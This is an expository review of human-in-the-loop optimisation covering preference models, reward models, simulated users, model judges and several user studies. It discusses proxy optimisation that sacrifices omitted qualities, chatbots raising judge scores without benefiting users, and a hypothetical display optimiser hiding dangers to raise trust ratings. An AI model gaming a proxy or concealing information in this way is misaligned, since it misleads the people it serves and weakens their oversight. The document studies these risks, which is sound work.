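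Their bound implies that comparisons need the same order of samples as ratings. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for Thompson sampling, which draws a random utility from the posterior and acts as if it were correct. But "the same order" ignores constant factors, so a click may still be less informative than a rating in a session that ends after 20 rounds.

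Xu and colleagues' experiments also show why it matters which quantity an optimiser keeps low. On 30 simulated utilities, a version of EUBO ended with slightly better options than their standard method but accumulated more than 2.5 times the regret, so a user would have seen many more poor proposals. The simulated users answered exactly as the theory assumes, so the experiments don't test those assumptions.

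In these proofs, convergence means that the utility of the options shown, or of a final recommendation, approaches the highest available. It doesn't guarantee that the user accepts the result. The utility is whatever function generates the user's answers, so if a user skims the summaries, the proofs apply to finding the summary that someone skimming would pick. They don't cover a user who changes their mind halfway or whose choices are circular.

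### The same formula in a reward model

Chatbot developers use the Bradley–Terry formula too, but a neural network takes the place of the Gaussian process. The reward model assigns a score r(x, y) to a reply y to a prompt x, and the probability that an annotator prefers one reply to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the network to minimise

−Σ ln P(preferred reply over rejected reply).

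A comparison adds 0.13 to this sum if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The largest corrections therefore come from comparisons that the model gets badly wrong.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) compare Gaussian processes with neural reward models in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of queries. On a test problem with ten variables, their Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while a neural reward model processed all 4,000.

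Standard training gives the network one score per reply and no measure of how uncertain that score is, so a developer can't tell whether it rests on hundreds of similar comparisons or on none. Cercola and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by applying the Laplace approximation to the network's last layer, and used the estimate to choose which replies people should compare next.

Reward model scores also have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt doesn't change any of the model's predictions, so a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily a better answer to its prompt than tax advice that scores 1 is to another.

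Pooling the choices also hides whether annotators disagree with each other or are individually inconsistent. If 60% of them always prefer a blunt reply and 40% always prefer a gentle one, the best-fitting gap between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the blunt reply. The gap would be the same if every annotator picked the blunt reply six times in ten. In both cases, training a chatbot to raise that score pushes it towards bluntness, even with users who would always choose the gentle reply.

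## Why keep a person in the loop instead of a fixed measure or a simulated user?

Keeping a person in the loop needs a reason, because human feedback is slow, costly and noisy, and there are alternatives. A formula can score thousands of summaries in the time a reader takes to judge one, and a language model can now simulate the reader.

The usual argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people care about some qualities that nobody knows how to measure well. Any measure fixed in advance will leave out some of these qualities, and an optimiser will sacrifice them. Even a measure learned from people's judgments goes out of date, because optimisation soon produces outputs unlike the ones those people saw. Evidence supports each of these claims, but not all of it shows that the feedback has to come from a human.

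### Qualities without a good measure

A stopwatch is good enough for a keyboard designer who wants people to type faster, but the quality of a conversation is harder to measure. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an AI agent handles a flight booking or a shop order and passes if the company's database ends up in the expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customers and rated the service. Whether the agent passed had little to do with how good people thought the service was, partly because an agent gets the same pass for completing a request as for correctly explaining that company policy forbids it.

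People's judgments may train a system better than a formula for the same quality. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot called Ant on people's comparisons of video clips, and separately on comparisons that a program made from the task's official score. The human comparisons worked better, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The official score also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful. The researchers ran the human version only once, though, and on most of their video games human comparisons did about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

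People also miss things that a fixed measure can catch. The official scores for the robot tasks included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because people can't see torque in a video clip. A sensor would be more useful than human viewers to someone worried about wear on the joints.

### What happens to the qualities a proxy omits

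In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete proxy does serious harm. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of several attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum, and limited resources cap how much of them all the world can hold at once. A machine maximises the proxy it is given, which rises with only some of the attributes.

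They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one didn't, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Ending at the minimum is harmful only if the minimum is intolerable, and their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For every level of utility u, the possible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, however low, any optimiser of an incomplete proxy brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The theorem also shows that without compactness, this guarantee of harm fails for at least one incomplete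 proxy.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the compactness condition. The condition holds if each attribute adds to utility and uses resources independently of the others, an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

Suppose a reader cares about the brevity of a summary, a, and its completeness, b. The reader's utility is

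U = −e^(−a) − e^(−b), with a + b ≤ 2.

The zero points are arbitrary, so a negative value just means a low one. Each extra unit of brevity helps less than the one before, and each lost unit of completeness hurts more. The optimiser knows only about brevity:

| Brevity (the proxy) | Completeness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1.14 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.74 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.14 |
| 3 | −1 | −2.77 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.41 |

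The proxy improves in every row. Utility also improves until brevity reaches 1, then falls, returning to its starting value by the third row. The final utility depends on how incomplete a summary can get. If completeness can't go below 0.5, the optimiser stops at a utility of −0.83, and the reader is better off than at the start. If completeness can fall to −2, the optimiser stops at −7.41.

That dependence also limits what the theorem implies for real systems. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but puts only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. This constraint fits their assumptions only if no attribute can fall below zero, and in that case the feed ends with a utility of 14.1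 out of a possible 20, which is a real but limited loss. We can predict a disaster only if we know that something outside the proxy can get disastrously bad.

### Letting the person change the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person inspect the world at regular intervals and either issue a new proxy or switch the machine off. This isn't enough on its own, because a wasteful machine could destroy a huge amount of an attribute the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only strategy that is safe in the worst case is therefore to switch the machine off immediately.

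They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the proxy. Under this assumption, the person should look at each attribute's sensitivity, the extra utility it would bring per unit of resources. If the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities, a small enough rise in the proxy also raises the person's utility. The person can then check the sensitivities again, choose a new proxy and repeat.

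In the summary example, brevity starts with a sensitivity of 1 and completeness with 0.14, so the reader should ask for brevity. When both attributes reach 1, their sensitivities are equal at 0.37 and the guarantee no longer holds, but in this example the summary is already the best possible. With more attributes, the guarantee can fail earlier, and reaching the best state requires a machine that can also hold every omitted attribute fixed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is hard to build.

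The machine must also change things slowly enough for the person to respond. A reader who checks after every half-unit of brevity will stop at the best summary, but one who first checks after three units will find that utility has already fallen to −2.77.

This is the best formal argument for human involvement, but it holds only if the person can see the whole state, know which attributes matter most at that moment, and put them into an accurate proxy. The reader who never noticed that a drug-trial summary had lost its age limit couldn't do this. They would keep asking for brevity, and the loop would drift despite their involvement.

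### Outputs that nobody had judged

In runs that used feedback only from the start of training, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent learned to keep the ball in play without scoring. These runs did poorly compared with runs that spread the same number of comparisons over training (700 on the robot tasks and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 on the games). In the spread-out runs, the researchers first asked for comparisons between clips of an untrained agent, then asked less often as training went on, about half as often once the agent had trained for twice as long. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and kept some comparisons for behaviour the agent hadn't yet learned.

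The feedback in the experiment came from a program, so the result is evidence for using fresh feedback, but not for getting it from a person. If a program can judge new outputs correctly, it can take the person's place in the loop. The case for a person therefore depends on the earlier claim that nobody can write such a program for the quality in question.

Human feedback was also cheap in that study. The researchers estimated that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36, or five hours at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing.

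### What it costs the person

Keeping a person in the loop costs money. People also get tired and contradict themselves, and they can find taking part unpleasant even when the optimisation works.

In *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022) asked 40 novice designers to tune a virtual hand for reaching objects in virtual reality. Four settings controlled how far the virtual hand stretched beyond the real one and how the controller vibrated near a target. The aim was to reach targets quickly without overshooting.

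Half the designers adjusted the settings themselves with sliders, for up to an hour. The other half worked with a Bayesian optimiser that proposed 40 designs, one at a time. The designer tested each one by reaching for 36 targets, then picked three favourites from those with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

The designs from the optimiser group overshot by 1.5 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm for the others, and speed didn't differ significantly. The optimiser group reported less mental demand and effort. But they felt much less in control and less like owners of the result, and they rated the process lower on creative support, mainly because they had less chance to express their ideas. The two groups were equally satisfied with their designs.

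The optimiser group's better accuracy may be partly due to practice. Each designer tested their own final designs, and by then the optimiser group had reached for 1,440 targets in formal tests, compared with about 450 for the slider group, who also practised informally. The optimiser group also spent longer on the task, averaging 78 minutes rather than 52. However, they explored more of the possible designs, while several people in the slider group said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning.

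The lost sense of control is easy to understand, because this optimiser used only the designers' speed and accuracy. They were in the loop as test subjects, and their opinions of one design could not influence the next. One participant said, "I wish I can just tell the AI I don't like it". Another knew that they wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the target, but had no way to ask for it.

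### Giving designers a say

Chan and colleagues suggested letting designers steer the optimiser with half-formed ideas, having it offer suggestions instead of orders, and telling them when it is deliberately trying something uncertain. Niwa, Koyama and colleagues (2025) built a similar system in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction*. In each round, a Bayesian optimiser generates eight promising designs. The designer can type a request, such as larger fonts, and a language model picks the design that fits it best and explains the choice. The designer can also override the system with sliders.

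Eighteen people with experience in interface design or software used sliders alone, an ordinary optimiser and this cooperative system to improve three web apps. They felt more in control with the cooperative system than with the ordinary optimiser, and about as in control as with sliders alone. Twelve preferred the cooperative system. The ordinary optimiser still found the best designs, and the cooperative system didn't do significantly better than the sliders. Niwa and colleagues note that the language model sometimes doesn't select the design that the optimiser would have chosen.

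So control seems to have a drawback, but the experiment exaggerates it. To save time, the researchers replaced user tests with formulas that calculated how well each design performed. A designer who sensed that real visitors would hate a page full of adverts got no credit for that insight unless the formula also scored such pages poorly. An optimiser needs no human judgment when a formula defines success, so the study couldn't show whether designers would catch something a formula had missed.

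A second study with 12 people compared typed requests with an earlier system in which designers mark off ranges of settings that the optimiser must avoid. Typed requests were less work but gave people less sense of control, and the results were about equally good. Across both studies, 91% of the requests described an outcome, such as higher user ratings, and only 17% mentioned a setting. This suggests that people would rather correct the goal than the settings.

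### Practising on simulated typists

Another way to ask less of people is to do the optimiser's early trial and error on simulated users. Liao, Belo and colleagues (2026) call their version HOMI in *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models*. They tested it on a floating virtual-reality keyboard, where the best key size varies from person to person.

HOMI starts from existing models of human movement. One is Fitts' law, which predicts the time needed to reach a key of width W at distance D as a + b log₂(D/W + 1). Another describes how far fingers land from the centre of a key. By varying a, b and the typical touch error, the researchers could generate any number of simulated typists, some fast and some clumsy. They trained a neural network on these typists to choose which key size to try next after each result. The network could then be used with real people.

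Real people may type differently from any simulated typist, so a second network checks how surprising each person's results are. From the fourth round, the more surprising the results are, the more HOMI relies on expected improvement, the standard rule that uses the person's own results.

In a test with 12 people, HOMI beat one rival method in the second round and both in the third. All three methods did about equally well from the sixth round on, and participants' workload ratings didn't differ between methods. Liao and colleagues state that HOMI outperforms manual adjustment and standard Bayesian optimisation, but their study with people included neither.

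HOMI's early advantage may still matter to the first people who use it. One of the rival methods learned from each participant in turn, and its first three participants had to use keys they called weird or far too small. HOMI's first three did better, though three people is a very small sample. HOMI still needed human data, because the researchers fitted the movement models to typing they had collected beforehand from five other people.

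HOMI can use simulated people fairly safely because typing speed and errors are easy to measure, and real typists' results correct whatever the simulation got wrong. Most participants differed somewhat from the simulated typists, and the system relied increasingly on the participants' own results. But neither real nor simulated typists could change the goal, which the researchers weighted 70% for speed and 30% for accuracy, so someone who hated making typos would still have got a keyboard optimised for that weighting.

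### Do language models behave like users?

No equation predicts how a customer will argue about a refund, so developers increasingly use language models to simulate customers. Recent comparisons of these simulated customers with real people are mostly discouraging.

Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too polite and cooperative. They gave all their details at once and tended to respond to the agent's mistakes by quietly changing course instead of complaining. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. The simulators also rated the service too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. On an index of similarity to human behaviour and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people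 scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The participants were paid to play customers, so people with their own money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

The errors also vary with the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English least well. Simulation underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that simulated the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. A developer who tunes an agent on simulated users could therefore improve the average score while neglecting the people the simulator represents worst.

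Simulators don't have to be perfect to be useful, so a better test is whether training on them helps real people. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small chatbot against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user, and another had learned from messages that real people had sent to chatbots. With both, training raised the scores that other language models gave the conversations.

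The researchers then asked 283 people to compare the results. The chatbot trained against the role-playing model won 51% of its comparisons with the original chatbot, which is no detectable improvement. Its score had risen without making users better off, so this is a measured case of drift caused by a simulated user. The chatbot trained against the simulator that had learned from real messages won 58%.

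On a separate benchmark, the more realistic simulator helped most with creative writing, role-play and editing. It made no significant difference in maths or coding, where success depends mainly on getting the right answer. Using a larger simulator produced a better chatbot when the simulator was trained on real messages, but not when it was a role-playing model. Suh and colleagues conclude that simulators should learn from real behaviour, so people are still needed as a source of data even when nobody is watching the conversations.

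Some evidence supports using simulated users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes earlier work in which simulated visitors detected usability improvements between two versions of a web page, though it finds that such methods still lack grounding in data from diverse real people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar slopes, so a simulator may reproduce a trend even if its messages sound wrong.

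### Can a model judge in the person's place?

It seems to be easier for a model to agree with a person's judgments than to behave like a person, as a simulated user must. *AutoSim* (2026) tested the same kind of model as a judge of search results and as a simulated user. The judge ranked competing search systems in nearly the same order as assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91. The simulated user wrote messages about three times as long as those of real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the same passages as theirs.

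Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judges on matters of taste. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that well-prompted models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that on subjective questions, model judges agreed among themselves about as much as a human panel did, yet recovered only 58–66% of the panel's agreement. The gap nearly closed on the study's only question with a verifiable answer. The models seem to share a taste that differs from people's, so adding more of them doesn't bring the verdict closer to people's.

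A judge can also score consistently without agreeing with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. It also notes that judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves, which is a problem if the model being trained is related to the judge.

Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as success. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. A model judge agreed with the majority 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because predicting a majority's choice is different from predicting one person's. If every pair of arguments divided people equally, 56% agreement would mean majorities of about 67 to 33. Even a judge that always picked the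 majority's favourite would then be wrong about roughly one reader in three. Such a judge may be fine for choosing a newspaper's front page, but it's a poor basis for tuning a summariser to one reader.

Agreement with human answers can also mean little if those answers were unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a judge tested against people's arbitrary answers reproduces their arbitrariness at scale.

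### When a substitute is good enough

The evidence for replacing the person is strongest when a task has a correct answer. A program can check whether code runs, and a model can apply a verifiable rule or judge which documents answer a query. In these cases a person adds cost and sometimes error. Using simulated users is also fairly safe as a preliminary step, as in HOMI, where real users take over before the system settles on a design and their results can override the simulation.

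Using a judge as the target of optimisation is riskier than using it to score ordinary outputs, even if it agrees well with people. Researchers usually measure that agreement on ordinary outputs, but an optimiser searches for outputs that the judge scores unusually highly, and the judge will overrate some of these. Suh and colleagues used different model judges for their benchmark than for training because a chatbot can learn the biases of the judges used to train it. Changing judges helps reveal this problem, but it won't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

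On matters of taste, a simulated reader often just replaces one proxy with another, so the optimiser raises a model's ratings instead of a formula's score. Whether this helps depends on how closely the model's ratings match those of real readers, including on the kinds of output that optimisation will produce. Developers can only find out by asking real readers about some of those outputs, so they can reduce the number of human judgments but can't safely eliminate them.

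In the drug-trial example, a model judge could compare every summary with the article and flag any that lost the age limit. It would probably do this better than a hurried reader. But the comparison wouldn't show whether this reader would accept 20 more words to keep the age limit, so the summariser still has to ask the reader.

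## Do people end up with what they said they wanted?

Asking the reader is worthwhile only if it gives them a better summary than they would have had otherwise. The studies that come closest to testing this recorded people's ratings during the loop, the learned utility, measured properties of the output, and people's satisfaction at the end. Ratings usually rose, though sometimes only slightly, and most people were fairly satisfied when the loop finished. The evidence that the loop caused this satisfaction is much weaker, because researchers rarely asked people to compare the final result directly with one that no optimiser had tuned.

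### Slightly shorter summaries

The largest of these is the summariser study by Ou and colleagues, with 360 participants. Half of them tuned summaries of three news articles. The other half tuned three photographs, with an optimiser that adjusted brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint. In each half, 30 people used each of six interfaces:

- one slider for a single output
- a choice between two outputs, with ties allowed
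- a slider for each of several outputs
- a ranking of several outputs, without ties
- a ranking of several outputs, with ties
- a ranking with distances, the hybrid of rating and ranking

People were trying to shorten summaries without losing the article's meaning. Ratings of the summaries rose by 0.005 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.1 over a full 20 rounds. The average summary got shorter by 0.087 words per round, or less than two words over 20 rounds. In an earlier study with the same model and articles, summaries started at about 53 words. The per-round figures assume that the paper's unit of progress is one round, which fits its standard errors.

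The fall in length is statistically clear, but it is small for readers who asked for the shortest possible summary. The average includes summaries that the optimiser proposed as experiments, so the ones people finally accepted may have been shorter.

The results table shows no detectable change in BLEU or the three ROUGE scores, which were used to check whether the summaries kept their meaning (p-values from 0.495 to 0.999), although the paper's text reports a significant effect for ROUGE-1. Unchanged scores could mean that the summaries conveyed the same content in fewer words, but they were shortened so little that there was hardly anything to lose. Each score also compares the summary with only one human-written version, and a summary could omit a crucial age limit with little change in its score.

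The text and the table also disagree about the learned utility, which rises by 0.011 per round in the table (p < 0.001). The tables are probably more reliable, because their figures agree with each other where a reader can check them. For example, the satisfaction table implies the same averages whichever interface is the baseline.

The result was stronger for photographs. Ratings rose by 0.012 per round, or about 24 points out of 100 over 20 rounds, and the learned utility also rose. Four of the five colour measures changed too, which shows that the optimiser was adjusting the photographs. But there is no correct direction for brightness or tint to change, so the evidence that the photographs improved comes from the ratings.

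### Which interface left people most satisfied?

At the end of each task, people answered four questions about satisfaction. They said whether the result matched their expectations, whether they were satisfied with it, whether the AI had improved it in response to their feedback, and whether they could have done better alone. Ou and colleagues combined the answers into a score out of 100. Their statistical models imply these averages:

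| Interface | Summaries | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 69.3 | 58.2 |
| Several sliders | 55.8 | 60.7 |
| Ranking without ties | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| Ranking with ties | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Ranking with distances (hybrid) | 64.7 | 60.1 |

The paper recommends the hybrid, but these figures give it little support. Users were significantly more satisfied with the hybrid than with just one other interface in the table, the one with several sliders, and only for summaries. The simple choice between two had the highest average satisfaction for summaries, significantly higher than ranking with ties. For photographs, the difference between those two was also significant, but in favour of ranking with ties.

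The paper's text doesn't match the table. It gives ranking with ties an average of 73.67 for summaries, about 14 points above the table's figure, and concludes that people were more satisfied with interfaces that showed several outputs than with the choice between two.

According to the text, the hybrid also scored higher than every other interface on ratings and learned utility in both tasks. The tables support this for photographs. For summaries, the hybrid's ratings were significantly higher than those from the single slider (p = 0.012) but not those from several sliders (p = 0.169). Its learned utility was about the same as that of the two ranking interfaces and 0.229 lower than that of the choice between two.

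Even the result for photographs is hard to interpret. Dragging a photograph towards "excellent" on a shared scale differs from moving a slider, so people might give higher numbers for equally good photographs. Learned utilities have no common scale, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean anyone was happier. The interfaces also didn't all use the same optimiser. Ou and colleagues checked that their optimisers beat random search on artificial problems, but that doesn't show the optimisers work equally well with people.

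The findings about effort are easier to trust. People using the single slider went through more rounds than those choosing between two outputs or using several sliders. Choosing between two outputs took less time per round than judging several, but choosing and ranking took about the same time per output. People recorded more ties with the hybrid than with the other interfaces that allowed them. Ou and colleagues count this as an advantage, but the optimiser discarded ties and so couldn't benefit from them.

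A designer building a summariser could reasonably ask users to choose between two options, since that interface was quick and left people at least as satisfied as any other. For photographs, the satisfaction scores give little reason to prefer one interface over another.

None of these scores shows that the loop helped. An average of 65 is above the midpoint, but people might have given 65 to the first summary they saw, or to one written with the model's default settings. Averages can also hide many sessions that never produced an acceptable result. In the same group's earlier study of 3D models, most loops failed.

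People also may not have judged the summaries carefully. Ou and colleagues excluded 275 of their 635 participants, and one rule required people to spend more than three seconds on each round of summaries. Most people take about 12 seconds to read 50 words, so someone who only skimmed could still have passed.

### Experienced users were less satisfied

The same group's 2023 study makes it even harder to treat satisfaction as a measure of quality. Ou and colleagues had 60 people use the hybrid interface, with 20 each tuning summaries, photographs and simplified 3D models. They saw four outputs in each round.

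People's ratings rose again (p < 0.001), but only by 0.002 per round, or about 4 points out of 100 over 20 rounds. The optimiser's own score, the learned utility, rose by 0.001 per round, which wasn't significant (p = 0.186).

None of the measured properties of the summaries changed significantly. The summaries got shorter by an estimated 0.12 words per round, slightly more than in the later study, but with only 20 people this could easily be chance. The paper's discussion says that participants improved the measured quality of the outputs, but its results for summaries don't support this.

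Ou and colleagues then divided the people in each task into novice, intermediate and experienced groups, based on their skill, how long they had worked in the field and how recently. These labels are relative, since nobody in the photo or 3D task called themselves an expert, and most of the people tuning 3D models had never done such work professionally. Each group had only six or seven people.

The more experienced people were less satisfied with their results (p = 0.001), and this was similar across all three tasks, yet the measured quality of the outputs was nearly the same. The paper reports a difference between novices and experienced people on only one of 15 measures (five per task), the surface quality of the 3D models (p = 0.046). With that many comparisons, one such result could well be due to chance.

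Ou and colleagues suggest that experienced people notice more flaws and keep looking for something better, whereas novices stop at whatever is good enough. This is plausible, but experienced people went through significantly more rounds than novices in only one of the three tasks, the one with photographs.

Part of the effect may also come from the questionnaire. One of the four questions in the satisfaction score asks whether the person could have done better without the AI. Answering yes lowers the score, and a skilled photo editor is more likely to answer yes than a beginner who likes the result equally well.

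If the experienced people were seeing real flaws, the measures did not detect them. A pharmacist who tunes a summary of the drug trial might be annoyed to find the age limit missing, while another reader is content with the same text. Its ROUGE score would be the same in both cases. A designer who judged the summariser by average satisfaction would then get a better score by recruiting people who know less about medicine.

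### Three days in a simulated car

Both summariser studies ended within a single session, and neither had a comparison group without the optimiser. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared optimised designs with others and followed 74 people for three days.

The participants watched simulated rides in a self-driving car whose windscreen displayed what the car had detected and what it planned to do. An optimiser could adjust 16 settings, such as whether to mark pedestrians' intentions and how transparent to make the planned route. After a ride, the participants rated their mental workload, how much they trusted the car, how predictable and safe it seemed, and how useful, satisfying and attractive the display was. The optimiser searched for the best trade-offs between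 these ratings.

One group had no display. The others got their first design in one of five ways:

- The average of designs by eight experts.
- A design the participant made with an editing tool.
- An optimiser starting from scratch, which had 15 short rides to learn from.
- An optimiser starting from the experts' design, with 10 rides.
- An optimiser starting from the participant's own design, with 10 rides.

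Everyone then took a three-minute ride on a new route and rated the result. *OptiCarVis* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), the single-session study on which this first day was based, reported that optimisation improved trust, acceptance, perceived safety and predictability without increasing mental workload. In the three-day study, Colley and colleagues described the first-day ratings as close across all groups.

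The differences were clearer when the three days were combined. People whose optimiser had started from scratch rated their displays higher on trust, predictability, perceived safety and satisfaction than people with the experts' design did. They also rated their displays as safer and more satisfying than did people who had made their own. Displays from the two optimisers that started from an existing design were not rated reliably higher than either the experts' design or the participants' own.

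It's odd that a sensible starting point didn't help more. One possible explanation is that passengers feel safer as they get used to the car, whatever is on the windscreen. People in the from-scratch group had already taken 15 rides in the simulated car when they judged their final design, while those with the experts' design or their own had taken none.

The experts' design was also a weak baseline because it averaged eight sets of settings. If four experts want a large, solid route line and four want a small, faint one, the average is a medium line that none of them chose.

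### Continuing to optimise or stopping

For the second and third days, Colley and colleagues randomly divided everyone who had a display into two groups. One group kept the design from the first day. The other group's optimiser carried on, with one more round each day based on the previous day's ratings. In that second group, every average improved:

| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
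| Mental workload (1 to 20, lower is better) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Predictability (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Satisfying (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Attractiveness (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

Over the three days, people whose optimiser kept running rated their displays 6.29 for usefulness on average, compared with 4.93 for people whose design was frozen. Average satisfaction ratings were 6.13 and 4.59, respectively.

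These large differences don't come entirely from better designs. They also reflect a sharp fall in the frozen group's ratings of usefulness and attractiveness over the three days, even though the display hadn't changed. People may have got bored with it, noticed faults on a second look, or started using the scale more strictly.

The optimiser also got only two more trials to search 16 settings, which seems too few to account for such a large advantage. Perhaps people liked seeing something new each day. To find out, researchers could add a third group whose displays change at random by about the same amount. If that group's ratings held up too, the benefit would be due to variety.

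Colley and colleagues accept that novelty and repeated exposure probably explain some of the gains. Most of the improvement in workload and perceived safety came between the first and second days, as they would expect from novelty. They regard the steadier rise in trust and predictability as more lasting. But the change in those two ratings didn't differ significantly between the continuing and frozen groups, so it's uncertain whether further optimisation caused the rise.

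The groups were also small, with about six people in each combination, because there were five ways of getting a first design and each was divided in two. About 15 people answered the questions about control and ownership. Those whose optimiser carried on felt more strongly that the design was theirs (6.00 out of 7, compared with 3.80), but Colley and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

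A more basic problem is that every outcome was an opinion. Someone who wants to trust their car presumably wants that trust to be justified. An optimiser rewarded for trust and low workload might hide information showing that the car had failed to spot a cyclist. The passenger would feel safer and be less likely to notice the danger. The study didn't test how well people understood the traffic around them or how ready they were to take over, so its results don't rule this out.

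### When practice looks like progress

Familiarity is an even more likely explanation in a study of displays for pedestrians. In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2025), 37 people crossed a virtual road 20 times while a self-driving car signalled that it was stopping. The optimiser adjusted the colour, blink rate, size and position of a light panel on the front of the car, and the loudness of a voice saying "Stopping".

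Over the 20 crossings, people felt safer, found the task less demanding and started crossing sooner. Trust, predictability and acceptance rose less. By the twentieth crossing, people had seen the car stop for them 19 times on the same street. That alone would make most people calmer and quicker, and Colley and colleagues acknowledge that exposure probably contributed to the rise in perceived safety. Ratings of the display's appearance, which practice would less obviously affect, stayed about the same.

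At the end, participants rated their satisfaction with the final design 6.00 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that it was the best one for them 5.97. They had no untuned design to compare it with. One participant wrote, "I did not realise I was controlling the design process".

The first five designs were the same for everyone because the optimiser had no data yet. For 34 of the 37 people, at least one of those five was still among their best designs at the end, meaning that no other design matched it on every measure and beat it on at least one. This is only weak evidence against the optimiser, because it is hard for one design to match or beat another on all seven measures. Still, nearly everyone saw a design they rated well in some respect before optimisation began.

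Selecting the best designs after people have rated them also inflates the results. If someone likes 20 designs equally and their ratings vary only by chance, following a normal distribution, the highest rating will on average be nearly two standard deviations above their typical rating. The study's published averages cover only each person's best trade-offs, so luck has probably raised some of them. To remove this effect, researchers could have people rate their chosen design again and use only the new rating.

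### Learning that the user can't see

Ratings given during a loop can also make the loop look worse than it is. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving through Interaction* how an algorithm can learn someone's taste very well while still showing them mediocre options.

Suppose a robot arm is learning how to hand someone a cup. The person cares only about gentleness, but the robot hasn't learned this yet, so it tries handovers that vary in both gentleness and height. One common algorithm chooses the options that would reveal most about the person's taste. It looks for options that are easy to tell apart but that its current estimate scores equally, because it can't predict which of those the person will prefer.

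Once the algorithm has learned that gentleness is what matters, it can find such options by varying the height. It might show one high handover and one low one, both only moderately gentle. It makes this kind of choice more reliably as its estimate improves. The person sees one unremarkable handover after another and may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

In simulations with four features, this information-seeking algorithm learned the simulated user's preferences more accurately than a new method by Dennler and colleagues, scoring 0.928 to 0.882 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The new method searches around the best behaviour found so far and picks options that are easy to tell apart. Although it learned preferences less accurately, it showed users better behaviours throughout.

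Dennler and colleagues then had 14 people teach two robots, an arm that handed over objects and a small tabletop robot that made emotional gestures. Each person used three algorithms without being told the algorithms' names. Participants ranked the new method first overall and rated it highest for adapting to their feedback, at 5.18 on a scale from 0 to 8, compared with 4.48 for the information-seeking method.

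Withholding the methods' names was a good precaution, since people might otherwise have favoured the one that sounded most advanced. But the questions were about what it was like to teach the robot, and people didn't compare the handover they ended up with against an ordinary, untaught one. The study therefore shows which way of teaching they preferred, but not how much they gained from it.

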